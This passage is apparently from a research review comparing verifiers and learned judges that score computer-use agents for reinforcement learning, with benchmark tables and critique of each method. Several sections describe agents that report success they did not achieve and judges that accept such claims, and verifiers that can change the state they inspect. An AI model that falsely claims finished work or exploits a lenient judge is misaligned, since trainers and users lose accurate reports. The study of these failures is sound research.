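3. Seek selects an earlier screenshot of the sheet and asks which cells in column B contain amounts. Analyze answers that they run from B2 to B11.
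4. Seek asks what is in row 11, in case it is a subtotal. Analyze reports a parking charge of 45.
5. Seek concludes that the total leaves out an expense. It fails the run and marks the typing step as a wrong action.

If row 11 had stayed below the edge of the window throughout the run, only a judge that could act in the environment could have scrolled down to see it.

SeekJudge's output is more detailed than a pass or a fail. It scores the run from 0 to 100 on seven points:

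- whether the goal was impossible;
- whether the goal was ambiguous;
- whether the agent explored an appropriate amount;
- how much of its path was redundant;
- how reliable the evidence of success is;
- how reliable the evidence of failure is;
- how much of the task the agent completed.

A small statistical model combines these into a single score, and a threshold turns that score into a verdict. Seek also assigns each step to one of nine classes. A trainer can use the graded score to rank two failed attempts at the same task, which isn't possible with pass-or-fail verdicts.

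Reading the images separately keeps each request short. For a run with 52 images, the largest request was about 12,000 tokens, compared with 48,000 for OS-Themis. Condense and Ground can also work while the agent is still running, since they don't depend on later steps. When Wan and colleagues used this overlap in training, the overhead beyond running the agent and its environment fell from 18.3 to 7.9 seconds per round of interaction.

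They tested the components on CUAStepBench, their set of 278 runs in which humans labeled the outcome and every step. They used DeepSeek-V4-Pro for Seek and Gemini 3.0 Flash for Analyze.

| Components in use | F1 for the outcome (%) | F1 for finding wrong steps (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Condense, Ground and the question loop | 74.9 | 45.7 |
| Condense and Ground | 72.6 | 38.7 |
| Condense only | 72.3 | 40.1 |
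| Ground only | 67.1 | 34.3 |

Most of the ability to judge outcomes comes from the timeline. The question loop adds 2.3 points to the outcome score, which could be partly chance on 278 runs, but it helps more with finding wrong steps. Condense is clearly useful. The evidence for Ground is weak, because removing it from the version without questions barely changed the outcome score and made the judge slightly better at finding wrong steps.

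SeekJudge's four-role structure doesn't make a weak model a strict judge. With an untrained Qwen3-VL-8B in all four roles, SeekJudge had 96.4% recall but 56.6% precision on CUAStepBench. CUAJudge with the same model had 62.1% recall and 72.0% precision. SeekJudge's balance between recall and precision depends on its threshold, and Wan and colleagues used one threshold for every model and benchmark. They improved the balance by training a 9-billion-parameter model for the four roles.

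### When additional screenshots hurt

Wan and colleagues support their design with an experiment on how well a judge reads a detail when it receives many images at once. They used a Codex judge to find the 123 runs in CUAStepBench whose outcome a single screenshot could settle. For each run, they gave that screenshot to CUAJudge, running on Qwen3-VL-8B, and gradually added other images. The added images were either other screenshots from the same run or noise images that took up the same number of tokens.

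Adding screenshots from the run lowered the judge's F1 from 68% to 61%, even though the decisive image was always present. With noise images instead, F1 stayed level up to eight images and then rose. The two inputs were equally long, so length alone can't explain the drop, and the content of the added screenshots must have interfered with the judgment.

The interference made the judge more lenient. Precision dropped from 56% to 45% while recall rose slightly, so the judge was passing more failed runs. This fits Li and colleagues' account of evidence dilution.

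These results do not contradict those of Yang and colleagues, whose judge improved when it received all the screenshots instead of only the last one. Additional images can supply missing evidence, but they can also distract the judge from evidence it already has. A judge restricted to the last screenshot may never see the decisive one, so the other screenshots can help it. Wan and colleagues measured only the distraction, because they chose runs that one screenshot could settle and made sure that screenshot was present.

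The experiment tested one judge design on one small model, using 123 runs from a collection deliberately filled with hard cases. A larger model might handle many images much better. The experiment gives a good reason to separate finding the evidence from reading it when the judge is small, but it doesn't show that every judge needs this separation.

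## The case for verifiers that inspect the environment, and for mixed rewards

Interactive verifiers inspect the computer itself, as rule-based verifiers do, but don't need a separate program for each task. When the agent stops, the verifier opens files, menus or settings to look for evidence. Supporters say that a judge that reads screenshots more accurately can't replace this, because some recordings don't show whether the agent completed the task.

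*VeriCUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026; not the Wang and Lu behind CUA-Gym) gives its judge the example task of opening report.docx, changing its title to "2026 Q1 Sales Review" and saving it. Suppose an agent types the new title and stops. The document looks right on the screen, but the saved file still has the old title. A small icon may mark the unsaved change, so a careful judge could catch this mistake.

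Other recordings have no such clue. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to turn on Do Not Disturb in Ubuntu. It opened the notification panel and clicked the switch. The panel then closed, so the next screenshot showed only the desktop. The agent reported success, but neither a person nor a model could tell from the recording whether the click had worked.

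### ProRe and its second agent

*ProRe* (Dai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) divides verification between two models. A general-purpose model, the reasoner, decides what to look for and gives the verdict. A GUI agent, the evaluator, operates the phone. In the main experiments, the reasoner was Gemini 2.5 Pro and the evaluator was V-Droid, a phone agent with 8 billion parameters. One example task is to move the note shy_king_copy.md from the folder StudyGuides to MeetingMinutes.

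1. The reasoner works out what a successful run would leave behind and writes a short probing task: find the note in the MeetingMinutes folder.
2. Once the policy has stopped, the evaluator carries out the probing task on the same phone.
3. The evaluator summarises the original run and its own findings as short claims, each linked to particular steps.
4. The reasoner discards irrelevant claims and any that describe effects of the evaluator's own actions. It checks whether the remaining findings confirm, contradict or add to the claims about the original run, and then passes or fails it.

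The policy had moved the note correctly. A passive judge, which only reads the recording, failed the run because the crowded final screen still listed a file with a similar name. The evaluator found the note in its new folder in 5 steps, while the original run had taken 11.

Looking for a result is usually easier than producing it. V-Droid completed 66.7% of the probing tasks on AndroidWorld but 53.6% of the original tasks. On AndroidLab, another phone benchmark, the figures were 65.9% and 27.5%. Probing also took about half as many steps. But the evaluator still failed about a third of its probing tasks, so the reasoner often has to judge from incomplete findings.

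Dai and colleagues tested ProRe on more than 3,000 phone runs, using the benchmarks' rules as ground truth. Its average accuracy was 93.7%, compared with 88.4% for the best passive judge, and its F1 was 83.0%, compared with 63.6%. In a test that added the components one at a time, the version without probing wrongly accepted 7.7% of all runs and wrongly rejected 3.4%. Adding planned probing tasks and claims reduced false accepts to 3.4% and left false rejects unchanged. If this test used each of AndroidWorld's 116 tasks once, that is a drop from nine false accepts to four.

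The result depends heavily on the two models. Replacing Gemini 2.5 Pro with GPT-5 as the reasoner lowered accuracy from 93.1% to 86.2%, and replacing V-Droid with the general-purpose Qwen3-VL-4B lowered it to 85.7%. Both are below the 89.6% the best passive judge scored on V-Droid's runs. Dai and colleagues used ProRe to decide when an agent should try a task again, but left reinforcement learning to future work.

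### VAGEN and its three stages

Cui and colleagues argue that ProRe probes too much and uses the recording too little. Its reasoner also plans the probing task without access to the run or the phone, so it may send the evaluator to look for something that doesn't exist. Their system, VAGEN, uses one model to read the recording and, if necessary, investigate further. In most of their experiments this model was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

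Before verification, a language model condenses the agent's text. It keeps descriptions of the screen and actions but removes plans and reasoning, which may contain false beliefs. The verifier then works through up to three stages.

1. It reads the instruction, the list of actions and the final screenshot. If these settle the outcome, it gives a verdict without using any tools.
2. If they don't, it opens earlier screenshots that the list of actions suggests are relevant, reconsidering after each one.
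3. If the recording still doesn't settle the outcome, it investigates the computer. It can run shell commands, run Python code, or use the mouse and keyboard as the agent did. On Android, only the last of these is available.

The verifier outputs a success or failure verdict with low, medium or high confidence. In the Do Not Disturb run, it opened two earlier screenshots and found no proof either way. It then took control of the desktop, where a notification was still showing. After first opening the wrong menu, it found the notification panel and saw that the switch was off. It confirmed this with shell commands and failed the run with high confidence.

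To measure the verifiers' accuracy, Cui and colleagues used attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a much weaker agent, at 361 OSWorld-Verified tasks. They checked every run that the benchmark's rules had passed and found no mistakes. Two researchers then reviewed the runs that the rules had failed. The table compares the verifiers, all built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the corrected labels.

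| Verifier | Precision, Claude runs (%) | Recall, Claude runs (%) | Accuracy, Claude runs (%) | Accuracy, UI-TARS runs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DigiRL | 85.7 | 72.8 | 73.8 | 79.8 |
| WebRL | 91.6 | 77.2 | 79.8 | 82.2 |
| ZeroGUI | 87.1 | 88.2 | 83.7 | 86.7 |
| ZeroGUI with the agent's action history | 87.7 | 89.5 | 84.7 | 85.3 |
| ProRe | 90.0 | 90.8 | 87.3 | 88.4 |
| VAGEN | 94.0 | 95.2 | 92.9 | 93.4 |

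VAGEN's accuracy is 8.2 points above the best passive judge on the Claude runs and 6.7 points above it on the UI-TARS runs. Part of this lead may come from the set-up, because the two ZeroGUI versions received only the last 15 screenshots of runs that could last 50 steps, while VAGEN could open any screenshot. Removing VAGEN's three tools for investigating the computer gives a fairer estimate of what probing adds. Without them, its accuracy against the original rules fell from 83.1% to 78.5% on the Claude runs and from 85.0% to 79.2% on the UI-TARS runs. Most of that benefit came from using the mouse and keyboard, since VAGEN still scored 82.0% on the Claude runs without the shell and Python tools.

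The two reviewers agreed that the rules had wrongly failed 34 of the Claude runs. Against the corrected labels, the rules were therefore about 91% accurate, with no false accepts. VAGEN's percentages imply about 14 false accepts and 11 false rejects, so it was slightly more accurate overall but had lower precision. A trainer who worries most about rewarding failed runs would still choose the rules for these tasks.

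On AndroidWorld, VAGEN scored 93.1% on the Claude runs and ProRe 91.4%, a difference of two runs out of 116. Cui and colleagues attribute the smaller gap to the simpler phone environment, where ProRe's reasoner is less likely to plan a useless check.

Cui and colleagues also used each verifier as the reward for training UI-TARS-1.5-7B with GRPO on about 6,000 generated desktop tasks, with 16 attempts at each. The agent's success rate on OSWorld-Verified rose from 22.4% to 34.3% with VAGEN and to 30.5% with ProRe, the next-best verifier. They didn't train an agent with rules on the same tasks, so their experiment is evidence that probing works better than passive judging, but not that it works better than rules. *Interactive Reward Agent* (2026) describes a similar verifier, which first lists the conditions for success and then checks them with system, application and GUI tools. An agent trained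 on its verdicts reached 34.0% on OSWorld.

### How VeriCUA learns what to check

A verifier with access to the computer can still investigate poorly. Wang and colleagues describe a task that required speaker notes on every slide of a presentation. When they prompted GPT-5.4 to plan the checks, its plan called for comparing every slide, even though one slide without notes would have been enough to fail the run. The verifier kept scrolling without reaching a verdict.

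VeriCUA trains one model, the Judge, to decide what to check and when to stop, and leaves a second model, the Probe, unchanged. The Judge reads the instruction, the actions and the latest screenshots, then writes three to five conditions for success and marks each as satisfied, violated or unresolved. The run fails if any condition is violated and passes if all are satisfied. Otherwise, the Judge sends the unresolved conditions to the Probe, which operates the computer and returns what it finds. The Probe gets at most two rounds, with up to 15 actions in each.

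The Judge first learns to imitate about 1,270 verifications by the larger model Kimi K2.6, all of which ended in the correct verdict. It then trains with reinforcement learning on 280 OSWorld tasks. OSWorld's rules provide the correct outcome before any probing, and the Judge receives the following reward.

| Final verdict | Without probing | With probing |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.0 | +0.7 |
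| Incorrect | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| Unresolved or unreadable | −1.0 | −1.0 |

This schedule determines when probing is worthwhile. If the Judge would be right with probability p without probing, its expected reward for stopping is p − 0.7(1 − p), or 1.7p − 0.7. If probing would change that probability to q, its expected reward after probing is 0.7q − 0.3(1 − q), or q − 0.3. Even if probing always revealed the truth (q = 1), it would raise the expected reward only when p was below about 82%. Less desirably, the lower penalty for a mistake after probing gives probing the higher expected reward when p is below about 57%, even if it doesn't improve the verdict at all.

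GRPO would normally compare several verifications of the same finished run, but that isn't possible here because the Judge's first investigation may change the computer, and repeating the agent's actions may not recreate the same state. Wang and colleagues therefore use REINFORCE++, which calculates advantages much as GRPO does but takes the mean and standard deviation from a batch of different runs, so the Judge needs to verify each run only once.

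The researchers measured how often the judges' verdicts agreed with the rules on 414 OSWorld runs, 100 runs on the phone benchmark MobileWorld and 100 on WebArena-Verified. Each judge assessed every run four times. Within each benchmark, all the VeriCUA judges in the table, trained and untrained, used the same Probe.

| Verifier | OSWorld (%) | MobileWorld (%) | WebArena-Verified (%) | Average (%) |
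|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroGUI, 4B model | 71.50 | 73.00 | 51.00 | 65.17 |
| VAGEN, 4B model | 65.34 | 70.25 | 56.25 | 63.95 |
| VeriCUA, untrained 1B Judge | 52.29 | 58.75 | 40.50 | 50.51 |
| VeriCUA, untrained 2B Judge | 66.49 | 65.00 | 55.00 | 62.16 |
| VeriCUA, untrained 4B Judge | 73.73 | 73.50 | 61.50 | 69.58 |
| VeriCUA, Kimi K2.6 as Judge | 75.85 | 74.00 | 59.00 | 69.62 |
| VeriCUA, GPT-5.4 as Judge | 81.88 | 64.00 | 58.50 | 68.13 |
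| VeriCUA, trained 1B Judge | 77.11 | 75.50 | 62.25 | 71.62 |
| VeriCUA, trained 2B Judge | 77.84 | 72.50 | 62.00 | 70.78 |
| VeriCUA, trained 4B Judge | 82.00 | 77.50 | 62.75 | 74.08 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that verification strategy matters more than model size. Their best evidence is that training raised the 1B Judge's average by 21 points, to above GPT-5.4's. The size of the Probe also made little difference. With the trained 4B Judge, agreement on OSWorld was 82.00% using a 35B Probe and 82.07% using a 4B one.

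The table doesn't fully support the claim. Among the untrained judges, the average rises from 50.51% to 69.58% between 1B and 4B, so size matters in that range. GPT-5.4's average is no better than the untrained 4B model's only because a 9.5-point deficit on MobileWorld offsets its 8-point lead on OSWorld. On OSWorld, where the Judge trained, the trained 4B model only ties with GPT-5.4. Training also improved the 4B Judge much more on OSWorld (8.27 points) than on the phone and web benchmarks (4.00 and 1.25 points), which it hadn't trained on.

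The stronger argument for training the Judge is that it saves compute. The trained 4B Judge used 47.6% to 59.8% fewer Probe tokens per verdict than GPT-5.4 given two worked examples, depending on the benchmark. This count leaves out the Judge's own tokens, but a 4B model takes little compute to run.

The savings come partly from more precise requests. In one run, the verifier had to check whether the agent had disabled LibreOffice's Presenter Console. The trained Judge directed the Probe to Tools and then Options, and the Probe found the setting in two steps. Without the location, it searched for nine steps and didn't find the setting. Across 33 OSWorld runs whose recordings lacked the decisive evidence, 61.9% of the Probe's actions under the trained Judge went towards relevant evidence, compared with 47.6% under GPT-5.4.

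VAGEN clearly beat ZeroGUI with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but with the 4B model it was 6 points worse on OSWorld. This is a reason for caution about interactive verifiers in general, because a weak verifier may do better with a fixed set of screenshots than when it is free to investigate.

### An agent trained on VeriCUA's verdicts

Wang and colleagues trained a 4B agent with GRPO on 206 single-application OSWorld tasks and held back 74 multi-application tasks. They counted a task as solved if at least one of four attempts succeeded. Before training, the agent solved 43.93% of all 280 tasks. It solved 45.36% after training with ZeroGUI's verdicts, 45.71% with an untrained VeriCUA Judge and 47.14% with the trained one. On the held-back tasks, the share solved rose from 17.57% to 22.97% with the trained Judge.

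These differences are small. The agent solved 123 tasks before training, 128 after training with the untrained Judge, and 132 after training with the trained Judge. On the held-back tasks, the number solved rose from 13 to 17. Again, no agent trained on the rules' verdicts, although each of these tasks has a rule.

The trained Judge also probed in only 4.28% of its decisions during this experiment. It still agreed with the rules more often than the untrained Judge (81.4% against 77.8%) and missed fewer successes. Much of its advantage as a reward must therefore have come from judging the recorded evidence better. Probing made a larger difference in the earlier test on OSWorld runs, where agreement rose from 74.09% with no probing to 82.00% with up to two rounds. But that test counted unresolved verdicts as wrong, so some of the errors without probing were cases the Judge had left unresolved.

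### Objections to probing

A verifier can change the state it is supposed to check. If an agent forgot to save a document and the verifier presses Save during its inspection, the file will pass. ProRe's reasoner discards claims about such side effects, and VeriCUA's Probe has instructions not to edit, save or delete anything. Cui and colleagues tested a version of VAGEN with a read-only restriction, enforced through its prompt and a second model's review of its actions. It was only slightly more accurate than the unrestricted version, which suggests that harmful changes are rare.

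None of these measures fully prevents the verifier from changing the environment. Cui and colleagues recommend running it in an isolated environment with limited permissions. During training, the trainer usually resets the machine after the verdict, so accidental damage matters mainly if it affects that verdict. On a user's own computer, the damage could be permanent.

Interactive verifiers also need a live environment, so they can't score old recordings, and the machine has to stay available until they finish. This is a modest burden in online training, where the machine is already running, but nobody can later recheck a disputed verdict on exactly the same state. Replaying the agent's actions is an imperfect substitute. For their accuracy tests, Wang and colleagues replayed each run six times and kept only those with the same outcome every time and similar final screens. Their results therefore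 leave out runs in unstable environments, where verification may be harder.

Cost and delay are stronger objections. ProRe costs about $0.063 per verdict, while the passive judges in the same comparison cost between $0.010 and $0.017. The roughly two million verdicts in CUA-Gym's training run would therefore cost about $129,000 with ProRe and $20,000 to $35,000 with the passive judges. VAGEN took an average of 17.4 steps to verify a Claude run, and the runs themselves averaged 28.5 steps. Supporters can reply that the staged design avoids probing when the recording is clear, and that complex passive judges such as OS-Themis are slow too. VeriCUA's low rate of probing during training is the best evidence that the extra cost can be small.

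### Mixed rewards and ADMIRE's milestones

Like a rule, an interactive verifier gives one verdict for a whole run and doesn't identify which actions helped. Mixed rewards address this by keeping a rule for the outcome and adding model-based credit for progress. One example is ADMIRE, from *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (Zheng, Mo and colleagues, 2026).

When a run passes the rule, GPT-4o turns it into a list of milestones, such as "Search button clicked". If a later success takes a better route, GPT-4o updates the list. At each step of a new run, a small text model compares a description of the agent's action with the next milestone and returns a similarity score, s. The step's match score is

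r = s if s > 0.75, and 0 otherwise

A match moves the system on to the next milestone, so the agent can't collect credit for the same one twice or skip ahead. The milestone reward, M, then depends on whether the run passed the rule:

M = r for a step in a successful run

M = k/K + 0.5r for a step in a failed run

K is the number of milestones and k is the number that the run reached. If a failed run reached three of four milestones, every step gets 0.75, but a step that matched a milestone with a similarity of 0.8 gets 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.15. The total reward combines M with the rule's verdict and a format penalty of −1. The weight on M is 0.3 × 0.99ᴱ, where E is the training epoch, so the rule's relative weight grows during training.

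Rewarding milestones gives the policy something to learn from when every run in a GRPO group fails, because an attempt that nearly finished scores higher than one that went wrong at the start. In successful runs, only the steps that reached a milestone get extra credit, which reduces the reward for unnecessary actions.

Zheng and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5-VL models on AndroidWorld.

| Reward | AndroidWorld, 3B model (%) | AndroidWorld, 7B model (%) |
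|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.1 | 32.8 |
| Rule alone | 26.7 | 39.7 |
| GPT-4o scores each step | 27.5 | 36.2 |
| ADMIRE | 31.0 | 44.0 |

ADMIRE beat the rule alone by 4.3 points with both models, equal to five of the 116 tasks. The paper's headline gain of more than 10 points is over the models before training. On MobileMiniWob++, which wasn't used in training and consists of small web tasks in a phone app, ADMIRE beat the rule by 2.0 points with the smaller model and 10.0 with the larger one. It added 12.7% to the time per training epoch, while having GPT-4o score every step more than doubled that time.

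ADMIRE's progress credit has several weaknesses. The text model's matches agreed with human labels on only 81.3% of 500 test pairs. The model compares descriptions of actions, not the resulting screens, so it could credit a click that had no effect. Every step in a failed run also receives k/K, even if it did nothing useful. Yet removing the progress credit hurt performance more than any other change Zheng and colleagues tested, so giving some credit to failed runs seems to help despite the noise.

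*StainFlow* (2026) describes a way to give credit for progress without a list of milestones. The method tracks the things that matter to a task, which it calls entities, through the run. If the task is to copy expenses from a photo into an app, the entities might be the amounts and their labels. Changes in an entity's state suggest which steps made progress, and the method then checks those steps against other parts of the run where the same entity appears, so it can connect evidence from screens far apart in the run. *StainFlow* reports improvements in reinforcement learning on AndroidWorld and in judging whether runs are complete, but it doesn't test the method with larger datasets or longer training.

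The main objection to mixed rewards is that they still need a rule for every task. ADMIRE uses the rule both to reward the outcome and to decide which runs can supply milestones. It therefore can't help with an open-ended task that no program can check, and it has no milestones for a task until the agent first succeeds. Zheng and colleagues suggest that milestones might eventually replace the outcome check, but they haven't tested this. A trainer could also let an interactive verifier judge the outcome and use milestones to reward the steps. A false accept would then do more damage than a single wrong reward, because milestones taken from the failed run could guide later attempts.

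## How often judges are right about recorded runs

A learned judge is useful as a reward only if its verdicts are usually right. Rules also make mistakes, so comparing judges with people who have read the same recordings is a better test. In *OSReward*, the broadest comparison so far, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 27 vision-language models as judges on 1,019 runs from Ubuntu, Windows, Android and the web.

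Annotators wrote about 1,500 instructions for the study, and their peers screened out nearly half, mainly for being ambiguous or unanswerable. The remaining instructions include open-ended tasks that no rule could check. Agents built on Claude, Gemini, Kimi and Qwen models attempted the tasks in runs of up to 100 steps. An automatic filter removed runs spoiled by a network failure or a frozen program. Three annotators independently judged each of the remaining 1,128 runs, looking at every screenshot, and wrote down their reasons. All three agreed on 75% of the runs, and two senior reviewers discussed the other 282. The reviewers discarded 109 runs of poor quality, which left 440 successes and 579 failures.

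Every judge used the same prompt and received the instruction, the last five screenshots, and the agent's reasoning and actions from every step. Claude Opus 4.8 was the most accurate, at 89.7%. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored 89.5%, or about two fewer runs judged correctly, and the weakest judge, Qwen3-VL-30B, scored 69.4%. Sun and colleagues describe 90% as a common working standard for a reward model, but they don't test whether training needs a judge that accurate.

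### Hard cases and balanced accuracy

Sun and colleagues also selected 284 difficult runs, mostly ones the annotators had disagreed on. Senior reviewers checked the candidates again and corrected 18 labels. On this subset, Claude Opus 4.8 fell to 69.7% and the average judge to 52%.

The published percentages imply that the subset has 86 successes and 198 failures. Claude Opus 4.8 recognised 60 of the successes and 138 of the failures, so it judged 198 of the 284 runs correctly (69.7%). A program that marked every run as a failure without reading it would get the same score.

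Plain accuracy can't distinguish these two judges, but balanced accuracy can. It is the average of success recall, the share of successful runs that the judge passes, and fail recall, the share of failed runs that it fails:

balanced accuracy = (success recall + fail recall) / 2

A program that judges every run a failure has a success recall of 0% and a fail recall of 100%, so its balanced accuracy, the average of the two, is 50% regardless of how many runs succeeded. Claude Opus 4.8 has a balanced accuracy of 69.7% on the hard subset.

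| Judge | All runs: accuracy (%) | All runs: success recall (%) | All runs: fail recall (%) | Hard runs: accuracy (%) | Hard runs: success recall (%) | Hard runs: fail recall (%) | Hard runs: balanced accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.7 | 91.1 | 88.9 | 69.7 | 69.8 | 69.7 | 69.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.5 | 91.8 | 87.8 | 67.3 | 66.3 | 67.7 | 67.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.9 | 90.2 | 86.2 | 61.6 | 61.6 | 61.6 | 61.6 |
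| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.7 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 59.2 | 90.7 | 45.5 | 68.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.9 | 73.0 | 92.2 | 63.0 | 30.2 | 77.3 | 53.8 |
| GPT-4o | 81.0 | 96.8 | 69.0 | 39.4 | 90.7 | 17.2 | 53.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 69.4 | 99.8 | 46.3 | 31.1 | 98.8 | 1.5 | 50.2 |

On the hard runs, GPT-5.2 has higher accuracy than Claude Sonnet 4.6, but its balanced accuracy is 14 points lower. It labels most runs as failures whether or not they succeeded, which raises its accuracy because 70% of the runs in this subset are failures.

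Sun and colleagues chose the runs in the hard subset for their difficulty, so accuracy on them doesn't show how often a judge errs in ordinary use. The two accuracy figures for Claude Opus 4.8 imply that it was right on about 97% of the other 735 runs. The hard runs make up 28% of the collection but account for roughly four fifths of the model's mistakes. Its accuracy on a new set of runs would therefore depend heavily on how many of them look finished when they aren't.

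### The leniency bias

The 27 judges together made three false accepts for every false reject. The collection has more failed runs than successful ones, but that explains only part of the imbalance, since equal error rates on both would give a ratio of 1.3 to one. Even the strongest judges made about two false accepts for each false reject. In two thirds of all errors, a judge accepted a run that ended before reaching the goal.

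Leniency is common among judges but not universal. Sun and colleagues claim that every judge accepts failed runs more often than it rejects successful ones, but their recall figures for GPT-5.2 imply about 119 false rejects and only 45 false accepts.

The researchers changed one part of the input at a time to see how it affected the verdicts. Removing the agent's reasoning and actions changed 22.7% of verdicts and lowered accuracy by an average of 7.2 points. The drop in accuracy was several times larger on the web, where the text an agent types often shows what it was trying to do. Removing only the reasoning changed 11.6% of verdicts and lowered accuracy by 1.8 points. Selecting different screenshots, or removing the red circle that marked each click, changed only 5 to 7% of verdicts and hardly affected accuracy. Varying the number of screenshots from one to sixteen moved each judge's accuracy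 by two or three points, with no consistent trend.

This dependence on text helps to explain why a confident closing claim can mislead a judge. The judge sees only the last five screenshots, so it knows about earlier steps mainly from what the agent wrote. An agent that misreads a number early in a run will probably record the wrong number and later report success without noticing the error. Its account then reads just like that of an agent that did the work correctly, and the final screen may not show the mistake. In one run, the task required the agent to run "git status", but the command never appeared in the terminal, even though the agent's account suggested that the work was complete. In another, an agent entered a plausible formula in a spreadsheet and saved the file, although the formula returned zero from data that clearly weren't zero.

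Judges also found it harder to catch failures caused by misreading the screen or acting on it wrongly than planning failures, which are easier to recognise from the text. The prompt in these tests warned judges that the action history might falsely claim success, but this didn't solve the problem.

Sun and colleagues' experiment doesn't establish their further conclusion that visual details barely matter. They compared removing all the text with changing only some of the images, and in the tests they describe, the judge always had at least one screenshot. The text also made judges more accurate overall, so the problem isn't simply that they read it. In Yang and colleagues' work on ZeroGUI, adding the agent's text raised recall but lowered precision, which is more direct evidence that an agent's claims cause false accepts.

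### More reasoning, repeated sampling and votes

Longer reasoning mostly helps weak judges. It raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy by 2.8 points but Claude Opus 4.6's by only 0.4. Moving GPT-5.5 from its medium to its highest reasoning setting raised its accuracy from 89.0% to 90.4%.

Sun and colleagues also ran some judges repeatedly on the same input, with randomness added to the output. Between 6% and 9% of verdicts changed, while overall accuracy stayed stable. Individual verdicts can therefore be much noisier than a benchmark score suggests. Changing the screenshots had an effect as large as this noise, while removing the text had an effect well above it. As with ZeroGUI's judge, voting over repeated samples can't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time.

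A vote among different models helps only if they make different mistakes. If three judges were each 89.5% accurate and made mistakes independently, their majority verdict would be right about 97% of the time. In practice, a vote among the top three judges beat the best single judge by only about one point, because the three tended to fail on the same runs.

In 99% of runs, at least one judge in the pool gave the correct verdict. Sun and colleagues take this as a sign that better ways of combining judges could help, but it is weak evidence, because a pool with one judge that passes every run and another that fails every run would always contain the correct verdict.

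Disagreement between judges can still show which verdicts to distrust. In *CUARewardBench*, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested seven open models as judges on 272 human-labelled OSWorld runs, about half of them successes. The most accurate model, GLM-4.5V, judged 82.0% of the runs correctly. A majority vote of three judgments, two from GLM-4.5V with different prompts and one from Qwen2.5-VL-32B, raised accuracy only to 83.1%. When all three agreed, 89.8% of pass verdicts and 93.3% of fail verdicts were correct.

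This improvement came from leaving out uncertain runs. Going by the percentages, the three judgments agreed on about 178 of the 272 runs, and about 92% of those verdicts were right. The method gave no verdict on the other 94 or so. Lin and colleagues didn't test the method in reinforcement learning, and they acknowledge that it might discard the most valuable examples.

Lin and colleagues also found that the prompt can make the same model lenient or strict. With ZeroGUI's prompt, GLM-4.5V passed 92.8% of successful runs and rejected 70.7% of failed ones. With SEAgent's prompt, which also asked it to identify redundant steps and the first error, it passed only 77.0% of successful runs but rejected 83.5% of failed ones. They explain that the longer list of checks leads judges to reject successful runs over small flaws.

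Of 53 errors examined from GLM-4.5V under the stricter prompt, 19 were attributed to faulty reasoning, 16 to misread images, 9 to misunderstood actions and 8 to missing knowledge of the software. Only one was attributed to evidence missing from the recording, because the agent had to compress an image to under 600KB and no screenshot showed the file size. For these fairly short runs, reading the recording better would have prevented far more errors than inspecting the computer.

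Judging single actions was harder. No single model was more than 67.9% accurate on 346 labelled steps. Lin and colleagues chose these steps partly for their difficulty, preferring correct actions that weren't obvious and wrong actions that looked reasonable.

### A judge designed to check claims

Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, tried to reduce false accepts by changing how the judge gathers evidence. Their Universal Verifier handles web tasks and works in five main stages:

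1. It writes a list of criteria from the instruction alone. If it read the run first, it might adapt the criteria to what the agent had done.
2. It rates how relevant every screenshot is to each criterion, then examines the most relevant ones.
3. It scores the run once from the action history and again with the screenshots. A discrepancy can expose a claim that the screen doesn't support.
4. It looks for unwanted side effects, such as an extra item in the shopping cart.
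5. It decides whether the user got what they asked for. This verdict is separate from the score for how well the agent worked, so an agent that met an unavoidable login wall can earn a high score and still fail the task.

To test it, the researchers built CUAVerifierBench from 246 runs by Fara-7B, a small web agent. Microsoft's experts labelled 140 of the runs, and annotators hired through the company Browserbase labelled the other 106. The table compares the verifier with WebJudge and with the judge from WebVoyager, a web-agent benchmark.

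| Judge and model | Microsoft runs: false-accept rate (%) | Microsoft runs: false-reject rate (%) | Browserbase runs: false-accept rate (%) | Browserbase runs: false-reject rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45 | 24 | 60 | 12 |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10 | 44 | 28 | 18 |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22 | 33 | 40 | 12 |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7 | 57 | 26 | 29 |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1 | 32 | 8 | 31 |

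The older judges also made fewer false accepts when run on GPT-5.2, but they rejected more successes. Rosset and colleagues conclude that the Universal Verifier's advantage comes from its design and not just from a stronger model. The comparison supports this, since the Universal Verifier made the fewest false accepts on both sets when all three judges ran on GPT-5.2. But the model probably contributes some of the strictness. In OSReward, GPT-5.2 with a plain prompt wrongly passed 8% of failures and rejected 27% of successes, close to the Universal Verifier's rates on the Browserbase runs.

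The result on the Microsoft runs is less convincing than the one on the Browserbase runs, because Rosset and colleagues used the Microsoft runs to refine the verifier over 32 rounds of experiments. But the Browserbase figures imply that only about 18 of the 106 runs succeeded, so the false-reject rate of 31% represents just five or six runs. A judge that marked every run as a failure would be about 83% accurate on this set, compared with 88% for the Universal Verifier.

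Human labels also limit what such a test can show. Rosset and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the matches that two people would get by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures agreement between raters, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. On the Browserbase runs, kappa was between 0.53 and 0.57 among the annotators, and 0.58 between the verifier and their labels. The verifier therefore agreed with the annotators about as well as they agreed with each other, though neither agreement was strong.

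The annotators then read the verifier's reasoning and changed 16.6% of their judgments, nearly always from success to failure. Rosset and colleagues report that the verifier pointed out failures the annotators had missed. If so, people are sometimes too lenient in the same way as the judges, and comparing judges with unaided human labels misses some false accepts. But a confident explanation can also sway an annotator, and the study doesn't separate the two effects.

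### Why the studies disagree

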